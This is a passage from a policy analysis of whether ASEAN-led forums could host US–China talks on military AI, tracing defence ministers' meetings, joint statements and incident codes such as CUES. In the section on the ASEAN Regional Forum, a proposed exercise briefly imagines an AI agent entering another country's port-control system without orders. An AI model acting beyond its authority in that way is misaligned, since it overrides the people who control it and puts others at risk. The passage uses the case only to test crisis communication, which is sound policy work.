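The meeting was still worth having. Neither minister could easily have visited the other's capital that autumn, because an official visit needs an invitation, a programme and usually something to announce, while in Siem Reap they needed only an available room. But Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in Bali the week before and wanted senior officials to keep talking, so Wei had a good reason to accept. A better test would be a ministers' meeting during a suspension with no recent summit to explain it, and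 the ADMM-Plus record since 2022 contains no such case. Siem Reap shows at most that the forum made it easier to hold a conversation the presidents had already approved.

### No minister in Jakarta, no meeting in Vientiane

When the ADMM-Plus met in Jakarta on 16 November 2023, Austin had no Chinese counterpart to meet. China had dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, three weeks earlier and did not appoint his successor, Dong Jun, until the end of December. Hours before the session opened, Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore the suspended military talks. The ADMM-Plus had no part in that decision, although military contact between its members is within its remit.

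Dong travelled to Vientiane, the capital of Laos, in November 2024 but refused Austin's request to meet. China's defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which had included a package worth about $2 billion the month before. Austin called the refusal unfortunate and a setback for the whole region.

The Vientiane meeting is the hardest to reconcile with the view that these forums can host US–China talks. Both defence ministers were in the city, Laos is on good terms with Beijing, and the regular military channels were open again. Five days earlier in Lima, Xi had joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was China's clearest commitment on military AI and was made directly to the United States. China still declined to let its defence minister meet his American counterpart in Vientiane.

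One explanation is that Beijing chooses which meetings to cancel by how much it would lose. It would lose a lot by cancelling a summit but almost nothing by refusing a sideline meeting with a defence secretary who has two months left in office, and the refusal would still make the news. China behaved similarly in 2022, when it cancelled the officers' talks but kept Xi's meeting with Biden. If this explanation is right, an exchange on AI between defence ministers at the ADMM-Plus would be among the first things cancelled in the next quarrel over Taiwan, even if both sides found it useful.

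### Kuala Lumpur and the channels Hegseth announced

Pete Hegseth and Dong met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, the day after Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The Peninsula's *China-US defense talks in Kuala Lumpur aim to strengthen military ties* (2025) summarises both sides' accounts. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Dong as saying that the Trump–Xi summit had laid the strategic foundations for the next phase of relations, and that better military ties would help prevent misunderstandings and needless escalation. Hegseth called the talks good and constructive, and said the United States did not seek conflict but would defend its interests and the regional balance of power.

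That weekend, Hegseth wrote on X that he had spoken to Dong again and that they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and deescalate" any problems, with more meetings to come. Xinhua's account of the first conversation includes no such agreement, though it appeared before the second.

Officers from the two countries did meet in Hawaii later that November, under the 1998 maritime agreement. But they had also met in the spring, so this was the old channel working normally. Neither government appears to have described a new channel since. Only Washington had announced one, as with the SI incident channel in September 2026, and China may prefer to keep such arrangements vague.

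The setting probably made it easier for Hegseth and Dong to meet. Malaysia, as chair, arranged a tea for ASEAN's ministers with Hegseth and a lunch with Dong, and the ministers held about 50 bilateral meetings around the main sessions, according to Malay Mail. Among so many meetings, a US–China one looked routine, and neither minister had to explain to critics at home why he had asked for it.

### How consensus broke in 2015

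The ADMM-Plus ministers did not sign a planned joint declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 4 November 2015 because they could not agree on whether to mention the South China Sea. The United States and Japan wanted a reference to the dispute, which China opposed. China was building artificial islands on reefs there, and an American destroyer had sailed close to one of them the week before.

American officials said that Beijing had lobbied ASEAN's members to leave the subject out, and that it was better to have no declaration than one that avoided it. China's defence ministry blamed countries from outside the region for trying to force the subject in. Malaysia cancelled the signing and issued a chairman's statement, which needs no other country's signature.

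The failure shows that a government can break consensus either by objecting to a sentence that others want, as China did, or by refusing to sign a text without it, as the United States did. Either objection would have been enough to block the document, including the paragraphs on which everyone agreed. A clause on military AI could be lost in the same way, even if no government opposed it, because of a dispute over another part of the document. Anyone who wants the nineteen governments to adopt AI language would do well to put it in a separate text.

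The US and Chinese defence ministers met in Kuala Lumpur in 2015 even though the forum failed to agree on a text. In Vientiane in 2024, all the ministers attended, but the US and Chinese ministers did not talk to each other.

### The text both powers accepted in 2025

Ministers have since agreed on joint texts. In the ADMM-Plus *Joint declaration by the ADMM defense ministers on strategic security vision*, from Vietnam's 2020 chairmanship, they endorsed the peaceful settlement of disputes and renounced the threat or use of force.

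The ADMM-Plus ministers' joint statement of 1 November 2025 shows how they now deal with the problem they could not solve in 2015. They reaffirmed freedom of navigation and overflight, self-restraint, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, without naming any sea. An American reader will think of Chinese coastguard ships and a Chinese reader of American destroyers, but each government could sign because the ministers did not accuse any country.

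The statement does not mention AI, autonomous weapons or uncrewed systems, although ASEAN's own ministers had adopted the Penang statement on AI eight months before. *ADMM-Plus Must Aim for ‘Principled, Purposive Action’ Beyond Practical Cooperation*, on the website of the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro (gibo.ph), gives the full title of the document, which commemorates the forum's fifteenth anniversary. Drafters of anniversary statements tend to keep to general phrases, and it is quite possible that nobody proposed a sentence on AI, so the omission does not show that Washington or Beijing struck the subject out.

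In the most useful passage for this purpose, the ministers promised to "facilitate timely, effective communication" among all their countries, including through the ASEAN Direct Communications Infrastructure, a set of direct lines that ASEAN built to link its defence ministries. The Penang statement doesn't mention hotlines, so on this one point the nineteen governments went further than the ten had. A navy that lost control of a drone could use such a line to warn its neighbours, but nothing in the text obliges it to, and the ministers describe contributions to their practical cooperation as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding".

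The United States and China have both accepted, in an ASEAN-led forum, that defence ministries should be able to contact each other quickly, but they have not agreed there to any text on what military AI systems may do.

### Seven days' notice for Cebu

The 2025 statement also welcomed the Philippines as host of the next meeting. By the following autumn, relations between the Philippine defence secretary, Teodoro, and the Chinese defence ministry were badly strained. China had imposed sanctions on him in June 2026, according to China Daily's *A late invitation, a regional cost* (2026), a commentary that the Chinese armed forces' website also carried. In September, Teodoro publicly attacked a Chinese diplomatic note during a visit to Seoul. Loo and Cepeda (2026), in *Teodoro’s public rebuke of Chinese note in Seoul risks adding tension*, warned that this could make relations worse.

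On 14 October, a Philippine public broadcaster reported that Teodoro thought it would be difficult to invite China under the circumstances, though other forms of participation might be possible. According to China Daily, Teodoro said on 23 October that his department had sent China notice the day before, a week ahead of the ADMM-Plus. The newspaper also reported that Beijing warned against "hijacking ASEAN" on 26 October and announced the next day that its defence attaché in Manila would attend.

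An attaché is an officer who represents the armed forces at an embassy. Yang Lei's rank, senior captain, is between captain and rear admiral. Guo (2026) notes in *Chinese defense ministry slams Philippines for obstructing China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* that Yang was the most junior representative China had sent since the forum began in 2010. Teodoro greeted the arriving ministers in person but had an undersecretary receive Yang, treatment Teodoro described as "more than courteous".

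Yang was able to speak. Guo and Liu (2026) report in *China sends defense attaché to ADMM-Plus; Philippines to blame for participation downgrade* that Beijing had said beforehand that its representative would stress dialogue, mutual trust and support for ASEAN's central role. Teodoro said afterwards that China had stated its position on regional and international security, and that the position was the same one its ministries always give. As an attaché, Yang could do little more than deliver a prepared text and take a message home, and had no authority to answer a proposal on AI or on anything else that Beijing had not already decided.

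It is unclear whether Hegseth attended the full meeting on 29 October. He was in Cebu the day before, and AsiaOne's *Hegseth reassures Southeast Asia of US commitment, pledges stronger defence ties* (2026), a Reuters report from that day, expected him to attend. But Global Times' *How the Philippines put up barriers to China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026) asserts that he skipped it, and that nine countries sent no defence minister, including the United States, China, Russia, Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia. The newspaper had a strong motive to make the meeting look like a failure, so its count needs some caution. If it is right about Hegseth, the American and Chinese defence ministers, whose conversation would have mattered most, were both absent.

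### No AI in the Cebu texts, as far as anyone has reported

The nineteen governments endorsed a statement on youth, peace and security, a subject from a 2015 UN resolution on involving young people in preventing conflict. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) gives the titles of two documents that ASEAN's own ministers had adopted the day before. One marked fifty years of ASEAN's treaty of friendship, the Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, and the other marked twenty years of the ADMM.

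None of the three texts is about AI, and none of the reports from Cebu mentions an AI clause in them. One may contain a phrase about new technology. But if the ministers had agreed on anything as specific as human control over a particular decision, at least one minister would probably have told the press.

Teodoro's opening remarks to the ADMM-Plus are further evidence of this. He wanted defence cooperation to rest on international law and the working groups to build on what they had done for maritime security, disaster relief and undersea cables. He then turned to food and energy supplies and the safety of migrant workers and seafarers caught in wars abroad. With the Iran war disrupting shipping and fuel supplies, these were reasonable choices for a country that supplies a large share of the world's sailors. But they left no one to promote military AI, which the Philippine defence department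 had listed among its key areas for the year.

### How much the host decides

When asked why China had sent an attaché, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang accused the Philippines of letting a "self-serving politician" abuse its position as chair and obstruct China. Zhang argued that this broke ASEAN's rule of consensus and infringed China's rights as a member of the forum. He also claimed that ASEAN countries had objected, though Guo reported "most" of them and the Philippine press "several".

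Teodoro rejected all of China's claims. "So it is China's position, it is not ASEAN's position," he said, adding that the other members would have told him if they agreed with Beijing. He also reminded China that it was only a dialogue partner and maintained that ASEAN alone decides how partners are heard (Angeles, 2026, *Gibo rejects China's claims of unfair treatment at ASEAN defense talks*).

China has the stronger case on the invitation itself. A week is very short notice for a defence minister, and Teodoro gave the date himself. He is right that ASEAN sets the procedures, but this does not help him much, because the complaint was that one member had acted on its own. Neither side has proved what the other members thought. Even Global Times concedes that nobody can verify whether they complained to Teodoro, although an unnamed source told the newspaper that many had opposed Manila's reluctance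 at the preparatory meetings.

The nine absences are also inconclusive. Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, interpreted them as a silent protest against the host. But Hegseth, the US defence secretary, was among the absentees, and he was plainly not protesting against Manila, having spent the previous day in Cebu promising to stand by allies such as the Philippines. Other ministers may also have had reasons unrelated to the host.

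The late notice is also a weaker explanation than Beijing claims. China had known for a year where the meeting would be. With a week's notice, it could still have flown in a deputy minister or a general, as it did for earlier meetings that its minister missed, but it chose the officer already in Manila. Ding Duo, a scholar at a Chinese institute that studies the South China Sea, said in Global Times' *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026) that the downgrade reflected the state of relations with the Philippines and that China would not lend its support to such activities. By his account, the low rank was partly deliberate and meant as a message.

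A territorial dispute with the host does not normally keep China away. Dong went to Kuala Lumpur in 2025, although Malaysia also claims part of the South China Sea. The dispute with the Philippines did not stop other meetings in 2026 either. The foreign ministers of China and the ASEAN states held their yearly conference in Manila on 22 July and issued a joint statement, according to a Hindi-language report by CRI (2026), China's state radio. On 15 November, about two weeks after the Cebu meeting, the Philippine foreign minister announced the "substantial completion" of an ASEAN-China code of conduct for the South China Sea, as Interaksyon's *ASEAN, China reach substantial completion of South China Sea code* (2026) reports.

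So the same two governments could work together on the most contentious subject between them, provided their diplomats handled it. The conflict was between Teodoro and the Chinese defence ministry, and sanctions had made it personal. In 2023 Beijing had itself cited American sanctions on Li Shangfu as an obstacle to military talks, yet three years later it sanctioned Teodoro, who would be sending out the invitations.

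China's dispute with the host probably explains why it sent an attaché rather than a general. It is less clear whether Dong would have come to a friendlier city, because he had also stayed away from Singapore in May, and Singapore has no territorial dispute with China.

China Daily blames Manila for the loss of "a possible China-US defense ministerial meeting", but there is no public evidence that either side had asked for one. Dong had already seen Hegseth in Beijing that spring. A host can make it harder for a minister to come, but it can't make two ministers talk. In Vientiane, Dong had turned down a meeting even though the host was friendly.

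The commentary is more persuasive about precedent. If a chair can leave an invitation until the last week, every partner's access depends on who holds the chair that year. A future chair with closer ties to Beijing might invite Washington late. ASEAN could easily fix this by sending all eight partners their invitations on the same date, months ahead.

In September, a month before Cebu, all nineteen countries still took part in Trident Resolve, an exercise in Indonesia that covered disaster relief, military medicine and cyber security. A China Daily article praises it but condemns a maritime exercise that the Philippines and Japan led for the ADMM-Plus that month near Scarborough Shoal, which China calls Huangyan Island. Only two other ASEAN members sent ships to the maritime exercise. Chinese officers were therefore willing to train in the same exercise as Americans during the quarrel, when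 Indonesia was the host and the subjects included disaster relief.

### "Bloc-building" on the sidelines

The Chinese experts in Global Times' report on the opening day also complained more broadly that the meeting had become an exercise in "geopolitical bloc-building". Their main example was a sideline meeting at which Hegseth and his Japanese counterpart, Shinjiro Koizumi, agreed to work on an "effective denial defense" along the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan to the Philippines that separates China's coast from the open Pacific.

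This is a fair description of the sidelines. The defence chiefs of the United States, Japan, Australia and the Philippines, a group known as the Squad, were also due to meet in Cebu. *India reviews defence ties with Quad partners at ADMM-Plus* (Rana, 2026) reports that India's defence minister met his American, Japanese and Australian counterparts one after another. ASEAN's ministers, as a group, held informal meetings with Hegseth and Koizumi. There is no report of one with China, though they had held a lunch with China in Kuala Lumpur the year before.

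Teodoro replied to Beijing about the invitation but did not answer this charge directly. He could have pointed out that allies used the Kuala Lumpur meeting in the same way. The United States and India signed a ten-year defence framework there, and Dong still came and talked to Hegseth. Beijing can evidently tolerate military ties among its rivals when it has other reasons to attend.

China's absence also made the complaint more accurate. A Chinese minister in Cebu would have held his own meetings, and the reports would have covered those too. If Beijing keeps sending junior officers because it considers a forum hostile, the forum will increasingly consist of people who agree with each other about China.

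The bloc-building charge matters for AI talks mainly because of the position it puts the Americans in. A US defence secretary who spends Wednesday planning with Japan how to deny China the first island chain can still propose an incident hotline to a Chinese minister on Thursday, as rivals did throughout the Cold War. But the Chinese side would want some assurance that the hotline was a separate matter, and that would be hard to give at a crowded two-day conference.

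### Hegseth's offer to ASEAN

The main American initiative in Cebu left China out. On 28 October, Hegseth proposed a "US-ASEAN framework for defense cooperation" to guide the two sides' work over the next several years. Angeles (2026), in *U.S. pursues new defense cooperation framework*, reports that Hegseth wanted to time it for 2027, the fiftieth anniversary of US–ASEAN relations, and that Washington was ready to begin discussions with Chan Chun Sing, the defence minister of Singapore, the incoming chair.

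Hegseth called the idea ambitious but offered no details, as The New Indian Express' *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026) notes. He described practical cooperation as better surveillance of the sea, armed forces that can operate together, and closer work among navies. None of the reports of his remarks mentions AI, but all three aims will involve it before long, since a navy that watches a large stretch of ocean with drones and satellites needs software to sort the data they collect.

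The offer is a little surprising from someone who had asked for "less Shangri-La" five months earlier. It gives the Pentagon a reason to take the ASEAN meetings seriously in 2027. He also described the American approach as quiet enough to avoid "needless escalation or public theatrics", which is close to how ASEAN's members want outside powers to behave.

This has both benefits and drawbacks for Singapore. Any framework needs the consent of eleven governments, including some that buy Chinese weapons, and Chinese commentators who saw bloc-building in Cebu will see it here too. Collin Koh of RSIS told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that chairing ASEAN was "particularly sensitive" for a country in dispute with China. Singapore has no such dispute, but it would lose some of that advantage by negotiating a defence agreement with Washington while chairing ASEAN.

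Chan's officials could limit the damage by offering China talks on a similar document. If ASEAN put the same short promise in both documents, such as to report a drone that has lost contact with its operators, the United States and China would each have made that promise to Southeast Asia without having to negotiate it with each other. The promise would cover only what their forces do around ASEAN's members, and it would not require the two countries to call each other.

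## The East Asia Summit and the ASEAN Regional Forum

The East Asia Summit's foreign ministers discussed AI as a trade and crime issue in July 2026, and there is no sign that they discussed its use by armed forces. The leaders had left AI out of their anniversary declaration in October 2025, and nothing reported from their November 2026 summit suggests they agreed anything on military AI. The ASEAN Regional Forum has more suitable channels, including meetings on cyber security and a dialogue for defence officials, but any agreed text there also needs North Korea's consent.

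### Scams, start-ups and digital skills

The East Asia Summit's foreign ministers met in Manila on 23 July 2026. Three of the 63 paragraphs in ASEAN's *Chair's Statement of the 16th East Asia Summit (EAS) Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026) mention AI. In the first, the ministers acknowledge that online scam networks are increasingly using AI and cryptocurrency. In the other two, under the heading "Economic Cooperation and Trade", they support "AI development, innovation and growth", note "the importance of AI safety and governance", and call for closer collaboration on "emerging technologies such as AI".

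"AI safety and governance" appears here between help for small businesses and partnerships on digital skills, so an official who cited it in a discussion of targeting software would have a weak case. In another setting, the phrase could cover weapons.

The ministers' passage on the South China Sea is more promising, though it doesn't mention AI. They welcomed "practical measures" to ease tensions there and make accidents or misjudgements less likely. A promise to report a drone that has lost contact with its operators would fit that description, though the ministers were presumably thinking of crewed ships and aircraft.

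The leaders' own texts contain even less about AI. In their twentieth-anniversary declaration, adopted in Kuala Lumpur, the leaders recognised "current and emerging security" challenges but did not name AI among them (East Asia Summit, 2025). They also decided to keep the summit informal so that they could speak candidly, which suits a conversation among leaders but makes the summit a poor place to negotiate definitions.

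East Asia Summit leaders adopted two texts in Manila on 17 November 2026, a general declaration and a statement on online fraud. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes both in some detail and mentions no clause on AI. The declaration covers undersea cables, freedom of navigation and energy supplies but names no conflict, not even the war that had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

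The fraud statement shows how specific the summit can be when its members want something. The leaders urged police, financial, telecoms and regulatory authorities to discuss ways of sharing information, and to investigate jointly where necessary. They also called for cooperation in freezing criminals' money and for joint operations through Interpol and ASEAN's police chiefs. They therefore identified which officials should talk to each other and about what. The US and Chinese governments have not yet done this in public for their AI incident channel. Military AI is a harder subject for the summit, though, because several of the nineteen governments defend it, while none defends scam centres.

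### Why the record is so thin

There is no public evidence that Washington or Beijing kept military AI out of these texts. More likely, nobody pressed to include it.

Part of the reason is how ASEAN divides its work. AI reaches the East Asia Summit through the officials responsible for the digital economy, while ASEAN's defence ministers have already asked the ADMM-Plus working groups to take up AI. The foreign ministers said in July that they wanted to avoid "duplication of work" among ASEAN-led forums. A diplomat who proposed a paragraph on military AI could therefore expect to be told that another ASEAN-led body was responsible for the subject.

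The meetings are also short. The July session lasted about two hours, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026), and the chair's statement covers topics ranging from El Niño to Gaza. The November summit lasted about as long. Southeast Asian governments have good reasons to discuss fraud and fuel, which already affect their citizens, before a hypothetical collision between autonomous vessels.

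The United States and China had little reason to change this. They were arranging their own dialogue on AI during the summer, and a paragraph in Manila would have given seventeen other governments a say in its vocabulary. If Zhang Qiaochu is right that China's foreign ministry wants to look responsible on military AI, the East Asia Summit should suit the ministry well, but these texts contain little evidence that it has used the summit for this purpose.

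### What a chair can write and what leaders must accept

A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting. The host normally circulates a draft and accepts many changes, because it doesn't want a public quarrel, but it issues the final version on its own responsibility. The East Asia Summit's nineteen governments adopt a leaders' statement jointly, so any of them can block it.

If Singapore wanted the 2027 summit to repeat the sentence from Lima about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, it could write in a chair's statement that "the leaders" had stressed the principle or, if someone objected, that "several leaders" had. Washington and Beijing would only need to refrain from disowning the sentence. Either could later say it had never agreed to the wording, and the next chair could drop the sentence.

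The United States and China would both have to agree to the wording of a leaders' statement. Repeating the Lima sentence would require no new concession, since each has already published it, but seventeen other governments could then quote it back to them. Russia and India, which also have nuclear weapons, would be accepting the same words. If Russia refused, the sentence would not be adopted, even though the two governments that wrote it still supported it.

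At the October 2024 East Asia Summit in Vientiane, leaders did not adopt the final draft of a statement presented by Laos, the chair. An American official told Reuters that the United States and several of its partners could support the draft, but that China and Russia would not because of how a passage on the South China Sea dealt with the law of the sea. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, blamed the United States and its allies for trying to politicise the text. As with the ADMM-Plus declaration in 2015, most of the document was not in dispute.

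The two kinds of text can look alike. The East Asia Summit's *2025 Chairman's Statement of 20th EAS on Inclusivity and Sustainability* (2025) opens with "We, the participating countries", as if everyone had signed it. But Malaysia "issued" this text, whereas the leaders "adopted" the anniversary declaration on the same day. The opening may mean that the drafters had hoped for a leaders' statement and settled for a chairman's statement. Any claim that the United States and China accepted a sentence on AI at this summit therefore depends on whether the text containing it was "adopted" or only "issued".

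A leaders' statement also gives officials a reason to follow up. In October 2025, the East Asia Summit (2025) issued one on preparing for disasters through local communities. Nine months later, the Philippines and Australia ran a discussion and scenario exercise on it in Bandung, Indonesia, for experts and the participating countries' ambassadors. A similar exercise could have the same ambassadors work through an accident involving an autonomous ship. They would learn how quickly such an accident could become a diplomatic crisis, but they could not direct a navy's response.

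A chair's statement is the most anyone could realistically hope for on a contested rule, such as one requiring a person to approve each strike. Even a line noting that some leaders had raised the idea would help a little, because officials could cite it the following year.

A proposal would have to be made early, because by July 2026 the foreign ministers already had the titles of both texts for November and ambassadors in Jakarta were working on the wording.

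### The leaders who were not there

China usually sends its premier to the East Asia Summit, while the United States has sent officials of several different ranks.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Phnom Penh, November 2022 | President Joe Biden | Premier Li Keqiang |
| Jakarta, September 2023 | Vice-President Kamala Harris | Premier Li Qiang |
| Vientiane, October 2024 | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Premier Li Qiang |
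| Kuala Lumpur, October 2025 | A representative other than Trump | Premier Li Qiang |
| Manila, November 2026 | A representative other than Trump | Probably Premier Li Qiang |

Donald Trump was in the host country on the day of each of the last two summits but attended neither. AJC's *Malaysia's Anwar calls for dialogue over coercion at ASEAN's East Asia Summit* (2025) reports that he left for Japan on the morning of the 2025 summit, before the leaders convened. ASEAN lists the United States among the countries attending, so someone else represented it.

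The 2026 session began at half past three and ran for about two hours. ABC News' *Trump Asia trip live updates* (2026) puts Air Force One's arrival in Manila at about a quarter to six. Jiji Press's *Philippine Calls for Stronger Cooperation at East Asia Summit* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents were all absent. Xi Jinping's absence was normal. EconoTimes' *Trump and Li to Attend Separate ASEAN Meetings in Manila* (2026) cites a Chinese announcement that Li would attend the China–ASEAN summit on 15 and 16 November, so he may well have stayed for the East Asia Summit the next day.

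Trump did talk about AI that evening, but at a meeting of leaders from the Quad, which includes the United States, Japan, Australia and India but not China. He announced a programme to speed up AI development and promised more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI systems across the Indo-Pacific. These announcements were the main AI news of the day in Manila. *아세안 정상회의 폐막…트럼프, 쿼드·아세안 정상들과 회동(종합2보)* (이, 박 and 손, 2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, describes the Quad's work on AI and critical minerals as aimed at China.

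The leaders' meeting still adopted its texts despite the absences, because officials had negotiated them beforehand. But the summit lost the chance of an unscripted conversation, since stand-ins usually have to consult their capitals about ideas that a president could respond to on the spot. The Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) asked whether Trump's late arrival meant that Asian partners could no longer rely on the United States, but noted that he was attending ASEAN's annual gathering for the second year running. Southeast Asian governments might reasonably hesitate to spend months negotiating a US–Chinese sentence on AI if neither president is likely to be there to adopt it.

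The more basic problem is that China currently sends its premier, who does not command the armed forces, to the East Asia Summit. Even if the American president always attended, the summit would not bring together the commanders of the two militaries. APEC's summit does bring them together. Trump and Xi discussed military AI there, in Shenzhen, according to Scott Bessent, two days after both had missed the East Asia Summit in Manila.

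The foreign ministers' meetings offer a better chance of direct contact. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met in Manila on 22 July 2026, the day before the East Asia Summit ministers gathered. They discussed Xi's coming visit to Washington and how to manage the two countries' differences, according to Arab News' *Rubio meets China's Wang at regional gathering where Iran war looms large* (2026). Xi's visit led to the American announcement of the SI Dialogue two months later. The Manila meeting may have helped prepare for the visit, but finance officials handled the preparatory talks on AI.

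### Two ways into the Regional Forum

The ASEAN Regional Forum has an advantage over the East Asia Summit and the ADMM-Plus because diplomats and defence officials both take part in its regular work. A discussion of military AI needs both groups, because diplomats draft the commitments and defence officials know how the systems work and who operates them.

The ASEAN Regional Forum could take up military AI more easily through its work on cyber security. Its ministers set up a regular meeting on the security of information and communications technologies in 2017, and officials held the first one in Kuala Lumpur the following year. Participants could add an AI case to the yearly test of the forum's directory of cyber contacts. For example, a caller might report that one country's AI agent had entered another's port-control system without orders, and participants would have to find out who could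 stop it.

Such a test would cost little and would not require defining an autonomous weapon, but it would mainly reach officials who deal with computer networks. If the software were steering a naval drone, those officials would need to call a naval officer, and a cyber directory is unlikely to list the right one.

The defence officials' dialogue would include people who work more closely with weapons than diplomats do. It meets alongside the diplomats' preparatory meetings, usually below ministerial level. The forum also has a more senior defence meeting, the Security Policy Conference, which China proposed and first hosted in Beijing in November 2004. China can hardly dismiss that conference as a Western platform, the way some Chinese officials dismiss the Shangri-La Dialogue.

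The low rank of these meetings could help, because Beijing would gain less by skipping one in protest. A Chinese colonel who missed a session on drone malfunctions would attract much less attention than a minister who refused a meeting. But officials at this level could at most draft something for their ministers to consider, and none of these meetings appears to have produced a US–China understanding on military AI.

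### North Korea's seat

The Regional Forum's six nuclear-armed participants are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan and North Korea do not belong to the East Asia Summit. If all six accepted the Lima sentence, it would cover two rivalries, in South Asia and on the Korean peninsula, where warning times are very short. North Korea is also developing military AI. In March 2025, its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a test of attack drones equipped with AI.

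The same membership makes agreement much harder. Under the consensus rule, North Korea could block a sentence that Washington and Beijing both wanted, or demand something unrelated in return for accepting it. North Korea regards its nuclear weapons as non-negotiable, and its diplomats might object to any text that seemed to invite questions about who controls those weapons. Or they might accept a declaration that listed North Korea alongside the established nuclear powers, which Washington would dislike because it would seem to recognise North Korea as one of them.

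UN sanctions create a more practical difficulty. A 2016 Security Council resolution requires governments to suspend most scientific and technical cooperation with people representing North Korea, which is a member of the forum. An American engineer could not simply explain to all the members how to test a targeting system or make a drone fail safely. The discussion would have to stay general, as much of the forum's discussion already is.

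North Korea may not always attend. It stayed away from the forum's ministerial meeting in Kuala Lumpur in July 2025, its first absence since joining in 2000, having broken off relations with Malaysia four years earlier. Its absence makes a discussion easier but removes the main reason for holding it in a forum this large. The ADMM-Plus avoids this problem for a technical exchange between American and Chinese officers, because North Korea is not a member.

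## Earlier rules for encounters at sea, in the air and under water

The United States and China have accepted two sets of multilateral rules for unplanned encounters between their armed forces in Asia, one for ships in 2014 and one for aircraft in 2018. Neither country joined a third initiative, on seabed cables and pipelines, in 2026. All three are voluntary, and crews have sometimes ignored the first two. They are still the closest precedent for a rule on AI-steered vessels, and governments could extend the rules for ships to cover those vessels with little new drafting.

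| Instrument | Drafters | Agreed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) | Western Pacific navies | Qingdao, April 2014 | Approved it | Approved it, after refusing in 2012 |
| Statement applying CUES in the South China Sea | ASEAN and Chinese officials | Vientiane, September 2016 | Not a party | Adopted it |
| Guidelines for Air Military Encounters | ASEAN defence officials | Singapore, October 2018 | Agreed in principle | Agreed in principle |
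| Seabed infrastructure principles (GUIDE) | Singapore and 16 other countries | Singapore, May 2026 | Has not joined | Has not joined |
| US–China memorandum on air and sea encounters | The two defence ministries | November 2014, with air rules added in 2015 | Signed it | Signed it |

### Twenty years to a code for ships

New Zealand first proposed CUES in 1994 (Zhou 2014, *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*). Navies took it up at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a meeting of navy chiefs held every two years, which is not an ASEAN body. They had discussed it since 2000, and by 2012 China was the only country still rejecting it (Le Mière 2014, *Managing unplanned encounters at sea*). In 2014 the Chinese navy hosted the symposium in Qingdao, and all 21 members approved the code on 22 April. Hosting probably helped, because the Chinese navy would not have wanted to block the main result of its own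 meeting.

The code is mostly a communications manual. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), a bilingual copy posted online, lists a vocabulary of signals and the radio channels ships should use to call each other in English. Under the code, a prudent commander should avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other ship, or shining lights into its bridge. Captains should keep a safe distance, but the code does not specify one. They may tell each other their position and intentions but do not have to. The symposium does not settle disputes about incidents.

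American crews in the western Pacific were training on the code within about two weeks, according to U.S. 7th Fleet's *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training* (2014). The best public evidence of its use comes from the following year, when the USS Fort Worth met a Chinese warship in the South China Sea. According to a Pentagon website, Admiral Michelle Howard told reporters that both crews had used the code and behaved professionally. Howard also said the two navies had agreed beforehand to use it if they met, so the code worked between captains who already intended to follow it.

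ASEAN became involved later, in July 2015, when China proposed talks with it on measures to manage risks at sea while the two sides negotiated a code of conduct for the South China Sea. In September 2016 their leaders issued a joint statement applying CUES there. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The 19th China-ASEAN Summit Issues Joint Statement* (2016), Laos and Myanmar agreed to apply the code although neither belonged to the naval symposium. The leaders wrote no new rules for ships, and most of their navies had already accepted the code. But the navy chiefs had not specified which waters it covered, and the leaders explicitly applied it to the South China Sea, the most contested sea in the region. They also adopted guidelines for a hotline between foreign ministries for maritime emergencies, set out in ASEAN and China's *2016 Guidelines for Hotline Communications Among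 Senior Officials* (2016).

The code covers only navies, which is its biggest gap. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised in 2015 to work on similar rules for coast guards, but none existed six years later. An AI-steered patrol boat could also fall outside the code if its government assigned it to the coast guard.

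### The memorandum of 2014

Washington and Beijing negotiated their own rules soon after Qingdao. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter came within nine metres of an American patrol aircraft, by the US account. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident pushed the US government to get results before the APEC summit that November. The two defence ministries held several rounds of talks before signing a memorandum on air and sea encounters. They also signed one on notifying each other of major military activities.

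The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972. China had long refused a similar agreement with the United States because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been, according to a press report on a Pentagon website. A code shared by 21 navies did not imply this, and the preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to the US and Chinese navies' part in developing the code. The multilateral code came before the bilateral memorandum and probably made it easier for Beijing to accept.

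The ministries added rules for encounters between aircraft in September 2015. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, saw the finished memorandum as a sign that both governments were committed to avoiding unintended incidents. The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) was more critical, because pilots have to follow the rules only "when compatible with mission requirements". A pilot whose mission is to drive away a surveillance aircraft could claim that exception every time.

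### ASEAN borrows from both

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted the Guidelines for Air Military Encounters in Singapore on 19 October 2018, after a working group of defence officials and then more senior officials had considered them. The guidelines are voluntary and cover unintentional encounters over the high seas, although one annex deals with aircraft that deliberately approach others to identify them.

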